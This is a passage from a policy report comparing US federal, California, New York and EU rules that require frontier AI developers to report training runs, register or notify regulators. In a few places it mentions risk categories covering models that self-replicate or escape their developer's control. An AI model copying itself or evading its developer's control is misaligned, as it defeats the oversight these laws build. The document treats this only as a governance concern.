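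Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good that lowers costs and lets academics study large models. But they thought developers should hold back potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that release was safe. They compared this to security researchers who keep quiet about a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. Hadfield and colleagues did not discuss open models. Their high threshold would have exempted nearly all open developers from registering in 2023, but if an open developer above the threshold had failed to register, everyone who used its model would have been breaking the law.

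Another objection is that people with bad intentions will not register. Hadfield and colleagues expected most developers who registered to be harmless, and saw this as useful because a developer who stayed off the register would attract law enforcement's attention. But the government would first have to discover the unregistered model. If the developer used it only internally, that would require an independent source of information, such as the chip inspections Shavit proposed.

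Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) later raised a more fundamental objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. A register based on that principle would list companies, so regulators would no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. However, they would not learn from the register alone when a company had begun a large training run.

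### What the Oxford statement had to draw on

Most of what the scientists asked for in October 2023 had already appeared in at least one of these five texts.

| Element of the Oxford statement | Earlier version | How close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory registration by developers | Hadfield and colleagues; European Parliament; Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Close |
| A capability threshold | Hadfield and colleagues, near and slightly above GPT-4 | Close, though they combined it with size |
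| Giving governments a view of emerging risks | Hadfield and colleagues; Anderljung and colleagues | Close |
| Registration by sellers and users | European Parliament, for public bodies and certain companies using high-risk systems | Partial |
| Registration of open-source copies | European Parliament, for the original provider's open release | Partial |
| Registration of derivatives | No clear version in the five texts | None found |
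| Monitoring of large data centres | Shavit, through the chips inside them | Partial |
| Satisfying a regulator before building or deploying the most advanced systems | Anderljung and colleagues, as an option; Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Close |

The Parliament's text came closest to covering derivatives. It placed transparency duties on companies that turn someone else's foundation model into a specialised system for generating text or images, but it did not clearly require them to register that system. It also did not require each person who copies an open model to make a separate entry.

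Shavit had deliberately left out copies and small modifications. Once a training run is over, anyone who has the model's parameters can copy them undetectably and run them on ordinary consumer chips. Shavit thought fully enforcing rules at that stage would mean watching what people do on their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Copies and small modifications were therefore the part of the Oxford demand that had the least precedent and that a government would have found hardest to enforce.

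## Reporting rules in the United States, federal and state

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day before the Oxford statement came out. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, and no federal requirement has replaced Section 4.2. California and New York have since passed laws that use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but attach different duties to it. From January 2027, large developers in New York will have to file a statement with a state office, the closest either state comes to a registry.

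### The legal basis

An executive order instructs the president's own departments, so to place duties on private companies it has to draw on a law Congress has already passed. Section 4.2 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. One provision lets the president demand information from any person, by regulation, subpoena or other means, including for studies of what American industry can produce. Biden could therefore act without a vote in Congress, in line with the suggestion by Hadfield and colleagues in July 2023 that existing laws might be enough to start a registry. Section 4.2 let officials collect information but gave them no power to refuse or halt a training run.

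The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, criticised the choice of this law. The risk that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon does look more like a matter of public safety than of defence supplies. The Commerce Department explained its reasoning a year later, in the preamble to a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could train large models, and whether those models were reliable and well protected. The government also had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

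This is a good reason to count the companies and ask how they protect their models, but a weaker one for asking whether a model can copy itself, which the department also wanted to know.

### What companies had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the duties. They applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could be dangerous if misused. The order did not explain what counts as demonstrating an intent, which might include a large chip purchase or a remark to investors.

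These companies had to keep the government informed of any current or planned training and of the physical and digital security around it. They also had to report who owned and held the finished model's parameters ("weights" in the order) and how the companies protected them. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful things.

The order did not plainly require anyone to run such tests. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, issued guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run for four dangers: helping people outside governments to obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for any of these had no results to report. Once NIST issued the guidance, companies would have to report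 how their models performed in tests based on it, which comes closer to an obligation to test. The Mercatus Center says section 4.2 requires testing as well as reporting, which seems right only for the period after the guidance.

A separate rule required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The government would then know where a large training run could take place, even if the developer did not report the run.

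Under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the order also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign firms that resell American cloud services would have to give the same information to the American company, which would send it to the department.

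### The interim thresholds

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the order contains two complementary definitions of the models it covers. One is a verbal definition that is partly a capability threshold. It describes a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or would do so after easy changes. A model still counts if the developer has added safeguards to prevent dangerous uses.

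The other definition is in numbers, which the order set as interim thresholds until the Commerce Department chose its own:

- For models in general, more than 10^26 operations.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, more than 10^23 operations.
- For clusters, a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in a single data centre and links between them faster than 100 gigabits per second.

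The order counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not escape by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A language model with a trillion parameters therefore reaches 10^26 operations at about 17 trillion tokens, and a biological model with 10 billion parameters passes 10^23 at about 1.7 trillion. A biological model with 5 billion parameters would pass 10^23 at about 3.4 trillion tokens, but it would have fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in the written definition. The order applied the interim thresholds to "any model", which suggests that the numerical threshold would have taken precedence over the definition.

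A cluster at the threshold could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at top speed, or 29 days at 40 per cent of it. The duty to report clusters therefore covered machines that could produce a reportable model within about a month. Smaller clusters could also produce one, but more slowly. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent of top speed would pass 10^26 operations in about 96 days, and the developer would have to report the training run even though the owner would not have to report the cluster.

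For foreign cloud customers, the interim test covered a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign company could therefore have avoided the definition by renting those 30,000 chips for three months instead of a larger cluster for one month.

### Quarterly notices

On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule that would make the order's reporting duties quarterly. Anyone who was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to start one in the next six months, would have to email BIS. So would anyone acquiring or planning a cluster above the threshold for clusters. The emails would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.

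The notice would contain little information. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company that had reported once would also have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row. A company that trained a single very large model would therefore report to BIS for nearly two years.

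According to Erben and colleagues, developers settle the size of a run much less than six months ahead, so companies near the threshold would have had to report some runs before they knew how large they would be. The reporting schedule would also have let companies start some runs before reporting them. A company that decided on 1 May to start a run on 1 July would have had nothing to report on 15 April, and its next notice would have been due on 15 July, two weeks into the run. If BIS had sent its questions that same day, the answers could have arrived as late as 14 August. The proposal never required the company to wait for BIS.

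The questions had to cover the order's three subjects but could cover others. BIS added a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to risks that raised national security concerns. This category was so broad that BIS could have asked about almost anything. In its preamble, BIS attributes this category to section 4.2 of the order as well, but that section doesn't include it.

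BIS kept the figures of 10^26 and 10^20 but changed how to count:

- Machines would no longer have to be in one data centre. Under the order's wording, a company with two half-size sites joined by a fast link fell outside the cluster duty. Under the proposal it would be covered, as long as the connections were faster than 300 gigabits per second.
- Top speed would exclude "sparsity", a technique in which a chip skips multiplications by zero. Chip makers sometimes quote higher speeds on that basis.
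- Multiplying two numbers and adding a third would count as two operations. The formula for training compute assumes this too, and a developer who counted it as one would report half the total.

The proposal also tied the reporting duty to the training run. The order's interim threshold covered any model that "was trained" with enough compute, which is awkward wording for a duty to report planned training. BIS defined training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning. It did not specify whether developers should add the compute from fine-tuning to that of the main run, so a model that crossed 10^26 only because of fine-tuning might not have had to be reported. BIS would have surveyed biological models above 10^23 separately.

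The duty covered American companies and their foreign branches, American citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States. An American developer could not avoid it by training in another country. Universities counted as companies, though few could afford a run of that size.

### Objections to the proposal

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The same objection applies to every law that uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, since compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. The order partly protected BIS against an outdated threshold because it required the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly.

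BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store the answers, which it called "extremely sensitive". A file describing every very large American training run, the location of the clusters and the measures that protect the models would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. The law required BIS to keep the information confidential, which bars publication but does little to stop theft. A public register with a few basic facts would carry less of this risk, but officials would also learn less from it.

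The time needed for reporting was a weaker ground for complaint. BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15, each would spend about 330 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time, which is very little for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s.

### What the government received

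On 26 January 2024, before the rule was in place and two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. BIS reported in the Federal Register that the survey had produced information on the subjects in section 4.2. It did not say how many companies had answered, and the Defense Production Act forbids publication of the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

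The survey probably recorded more plans than finished models, because in September 2024 BIS still believed that 10^26 operations was more than had been used to train "all or virtually all models in use". BIS mentions no later survey. Companies that had already answered this one would only have had to report changes in their quarterly notices.

The notices never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders, including the one the proposed rule was meant to carry out.

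For nearly fifteen months, the United States required companies to report training runs, and the only known result is one confidential survey. That is little evidence of whether regular reporting would have worked. The order is better evidence that a government can start collecting such information quickly, at least when it needs no new law. It also shows that a new president can easily end a duty that rests on an executive order.

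### California: published frameworks and incident reports

California's governor approved Senate Bill 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on 29 September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Unlike the Commerce proposal, it explicitly counts fine-tuning and other later changes toward that total.

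A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Because intended use counts, the law can cover a company from the start of training rather than only once its run crosses the threshold, perhaps after several months. The law counts the developer's own use of compute, so someone who downloads a very large open model and adjusts it slightly would apparently not become a frontier developer. The Oxford signatories, however, wanted people to register derivatives.

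Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, respond to them and protect unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

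When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short report on the model's uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The confidential summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

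Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The theft of a model's parameters counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. This law would therefore not require a developer to report that a foreign government had stolen its frontier model if nobody was hurt.

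None of this shows California that a training run has begun. The publication of a framework is at most a clue. A company with enough revenue must publish one if it starts its first run above 10^26 operations, but many leading developers had already done so voluntarily, and the same framework covers every later run. The summaries on internal use are more informative because they cover models that a company never releases, but those models already work well enough to use.

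Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Outsiders would have trouble doing so now, because the law does not require developers to disclose their training compute.

### New York: a list of developers

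Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be more like California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The amendment replaced the Act's main text entirely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

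New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the RAISE Act, copies much of the Californian law, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The two states require nearly identical frameworks and release reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

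The largest difference is New York's disclosure requirement, which has no counterpart in California. According to New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

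| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Disclosure statement | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
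| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Fine for a missing disclosure statement | Not applicable | $1,000 a day |

The statement must list the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. For a private company, the owners include anyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. The developer must also pay a share of the office's running costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change significantly or the model changes owner.

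This is a form of registration, and the law uses that word once, in the passage on company owners. But New York will register companies, not models or training runs. The required details do not include any model's name, training compute or training start date. A company could file in January 2027 and start three very large runs before its renewal two years later. The company would have no reason to update its statement, since a new run would not change its address or owners. These required details fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating developers.

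The procedure is closer to the registration that McKernon and colleagues proposed than to licensing. The law bans developing a model without a statement, as a licensing law might, but it gives the office no grounds for refusing a completed one.

The penalty is also mild. A company that never filed would owe a fine of $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the costs. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the fine is less than 0.1% of revenue. The published list may be more effective, because customers and journalists could see which companies were missing. They would have to learn from another source which companies had trained a model above 10^26 operations, though the best-known ones would be easy to guess.

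The office may be able to make the list more useful by asking developers for the size and start date of each training run. The statement has to contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A developer might object that the legislature listed the contents of the statement and did not include training runs. The law exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research, and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The location requirement probably excludes few leading developers, since almost all of them have users there.

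### Federal proposals in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government certain models, called "covered frontier models", before releasing them. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as voluntary disclosure. Like the London statement's cyber threshold, the arrangement applies only once a model is finished.

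An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave officials up to 90 days with each model, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026). The administration withdrew that draft on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The signed order allows 30 days and explicitly prohibits any requirement for a licence or advance clearance. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the administration wanted to see advanced models without having to approve them.

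Biden's order also aimed to keep the government informed, but it made reporting compulsory, starting with the plan for a training run. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the old one.

On 23 July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large frontier developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public registry. Like New York's registry, it would list developers.

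The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model but defines large developers differently from California and New York. Over the previous three years, a developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The bill would therefore cover some well-funded companies that earn too little to count as large in either state. A company with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales would fall outside all three definitions.

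Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As algorithms improve, officials might want to lower it, which would require another act of Congress. The restriction would make sense if the main danger were too many harmless models exceeding the threshold.

The bill also goes beyond registration by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. The Secretary could use this power to suspend a training run, which section 4.2 never allowed. The government would first have to find out about the run, and the summary mentions no duty to announce one. It would most likely find out from an independent verification organisation, a licensed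 body that each of the very largest developers would have to hire. The organisation would have access to the developer's records at any time and would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill's maximum fine for breaking the transparency and reporting rules, which include registration, would be $1 million per violation per day, a thousand times New York's daily fine for a missing statement. However, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees.

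Other bills would collect different information or act at a different stage. A House bill introduced on 25 June would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn would create a public registry for foreign AI developers, who would have to register as foreign agents. Foreign-agent registration is normally meant to reveal foreign influence, and this registry would leave out American companies.

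Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed the 2023 licensing framework, have also written a bill on testing. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An earlier bill came closer to covering the training run itself. Its definition of a developer included anyone taking steps to start a training run for a covered model, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). That bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

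On 10 September 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That power would be closer to licensing than to registration. Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

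In the most recent of these proposals, made in October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group published its plan while a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was working out how the government should deal with developers. Such disclosures could show how much of the work AI systems are doing themselves, which training compute does not reveal.

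### Attempts to override state law

The state laws may not last in their present form. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objected that some states regulate beyond their own borders and so interfere with trade between states. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration also needs Congress to act. In March 2026 the administration published recommendations for a single national approach.

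Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The summary of their July bill mentions no time limit. The bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The summary lists the California and New York laws, and one from Illinois, as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

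If the bill passed, it would probably replace New York's registry with a federal one that has higher fines and similar gaps. New York might argue that its disclosure statement would survive, because a list of owners and addresses is not information about catastrophic risk. That argument seems weak, given that the sponsors have named the RAISE Act as a target. The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws.

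California and New York both let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and California's annual review must take account of federal definitions. New York's disclosure duty begins on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

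## Notification of general-purpose models in the European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of the largest models they intend to offer in the European Union. In practice, the threshold for notification is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement a year later. It has not said how many models developers have notified, and it appears not to have published the model list that the Act requires.

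### From threshold to notice

The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, these include models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act leaves the Commission to specify how to measure these capabilities, but presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them.

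According to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a model's provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission explains when a provider should know that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Companies have to reserve chips before a large run, so they should estimate the total compute before starting and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If it does not, they must keep track of the total during training and for the rest of the model's life.

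Suppose a company completes its estimate on 1 June and starts training on 8 June. Its two weeks to give notice end on 15 June, so the notice could arrive a week into the run. If the company could instead wait until it had used 10^25 FLOP, a run on 10,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent of top speed would take 29 days to reach that threshold, and the company would then have another two weeks.

The notice can be very short. The Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines do not require the provider to say at this stage where the chips are or how they are secured, although the US Commerce Department wanted to know both.

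Although the Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, notification currently depends on compute. The Commission's guidelines list only two triggers, the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a related rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission confirms in its answers to common questions that it does not expect providers to notify it of models below 10^25 FLOP. A company that trained an exceptionally capable model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have nothing to report unless the Commission decided that the model posed a systemic risk.

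The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that follows a different reading risks a dispute.

### Where 10^25 came from

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 had no compute threshold. Negotiators for the Parliament, the member states' governments and the Commission added the figure of 10^25 during their final talks in late 2023. The talks were private, and neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who proposed the number.

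The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the initial threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a few companies were developing.

This may explain why the negotiators chose a threshold ten times lower than the one in President Biden's executive order, issued a few weeks before they finished. Virtually no model in use had reached the American threshold, which suited an order meant to give advance notice of the next generation. A European law on models offered for sale would have applied to almost nothing with the same threshold. The negotiators probably knew of the American threshold, but there is no evidence that they derived theirs from it. They could not have taken one from the scientists' Oxford statement, which contained no figure.

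The technical studies came after the Act had set the threshold figure. The JRC (2025), the Commission's in-house research service, reports that it worked with a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 on how to classify models. Their reports, including the one by Erben and colleagues, informed the guidelines on applying the threshold.

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms could justify lowering the threshold, because they make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable. More efficient hardware could justify raising it, because cheaper computing lets more companies exceed the threshold with models well behind the frontier.

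### Contesting the classification

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can also argue that its model should not count as one with systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proving that the model is exceptional.

The most promising argument against the classification is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider can submit test results or, if the model is still being trained, forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's design, size, training data and methods. A company that contests the classification will therefore probably tell the Commission far more than one that accepts it.

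Providers may find it easier over time to argue that a model above the threshold does not present systemic risks. The Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time of notification, and its guidelines say this standard will move as capabilities increase. If the best models need more and more compute while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, more of the models above it will be less capable than the best ones. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should have a better chance than one at 10^26.

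A provider cannot use its safety measures to argue that the safety duties should not apply to its model, because a company could then escape those duties by promising to do what they require. If a provider said that its model refuses all questions about biological weapons, for example, the Commission would treat the refusals as a way of managing the risk, which the provider has to do anyway.

Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. The provider must meet all the duties in the meantime, so it can't delay them by submitting a weak argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance because further training makes the model much more capable.

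### Models the Commission designates itself

The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the model's reach. Test results include how independently the model can act and which tools it can use. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

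This power could cover the exceptionally capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or a less capable model that a very large number of businesses depend on. The Commission would first have to learn of the model, probably after its release, so designation does not give the early warning that notification can. The scientific panel was also slow to start. A year after the duties began, the Commission wrote in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the panel had "recently held its first meeting".

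A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. In that case the extra duties apply from when the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not postpone them.

### What follows from classification, and what every provider must record

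Notification matters mainly because of the duties that come with it. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

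The Commission counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or if a model copies itself out of its developer's control. California's law covers theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

These duties continue throughout the model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run. The Commission also encourages providers to stay in informal contact with the AI Office during training. A single notice can therefore lead to a long exchange of information, even though the Act does not require regular reports like the quarterly ones the US Commerce Department proposed.

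Providers of all general-purpose models, including the many below 10^25 FLOP, must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute and the known or estimated energy consumption. They do not have to send it to the Commission unless the AI Office asks for it. The AI Office can therefore find out the training compute of a smaller model, but only if it knows the model exists and asks.

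Providers of open-source models do not have to keep this documentation if they publish the parameters and do not charge for the model in any form. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that gives away a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has the same duty to notify as one that sells access to it.

The Commission uses a much lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP to decide which models are general-purpose. A model must also be able to generate text or speech, or to make images or video from text. The Commission's consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because some of the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profit groups that trained them only for research.

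The 10^23 FLOP threshold is the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters, the size that the Act's preamble associates with general ability. Compute and parameter count correspond only loosely. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

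### Which computation counts

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. This is broader than the rule Heim and Koessler preferred. The guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not need to count |
| --- | --- |
| The main training run | Tests of the finished model, including red-teaming |
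| Fine-tuning and other later training by the same provider | Research experiments that only teach the staff something |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
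| | Training helper models, such as those that score the main model's answers |

If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. This rule matters more as developers increasingly rely on such methods. A model might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run and another 3 × 10^24 in later training, which would take it over the threshold months after the main run ended. The provider would have to notify the Commission as soon as it knew this would happen.

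Providers can use either of the two standard methods, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore use 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and would not have to notify the Commission until its own monitoring revealed the difference.

The European Commission treats everything the same provider develops from one main training run as a single model, even if the company sells later versions under new names. There should therefore be fewer notifications than product launches. The Commission says it chose this approach for legal certainty, because it is hard to say how much further training makes a new model. It also acknowledges that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release counts as a new model.

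All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the Irish research group AIAL says it intends to treat two recent releases, Luna and Sol, as separate models with separate summaries, because it considers both advanced enough to pose systemic risks. Under the Commission's approach, by contrast, whether they count as separate models would depend on whether they came from the same main training run.

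### Modified models

The Commission's rule covers very few of the derivatives that the Oxford signatories wanted registered. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. As an indicative test, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A third of that is roughly 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for a new model. If a company used that much compute to modify Llama, the modified model would also count as a systemic risk and the company would have to notify the Commission. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

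If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the Llama example, a company that could not determine the original compute would face a threshold four times lower than one that could, which gives companies a good reason to find out the figure.

The Commission accepts that few modifications meet this test today. It chose a relative test partly because the same amount of new training data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. But some dangerous changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, can take very little training compute, and the person who made them would not have to notify anyone.

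### Models that stay inside the company

The notification duty is part of the AI Act, which applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (scope clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

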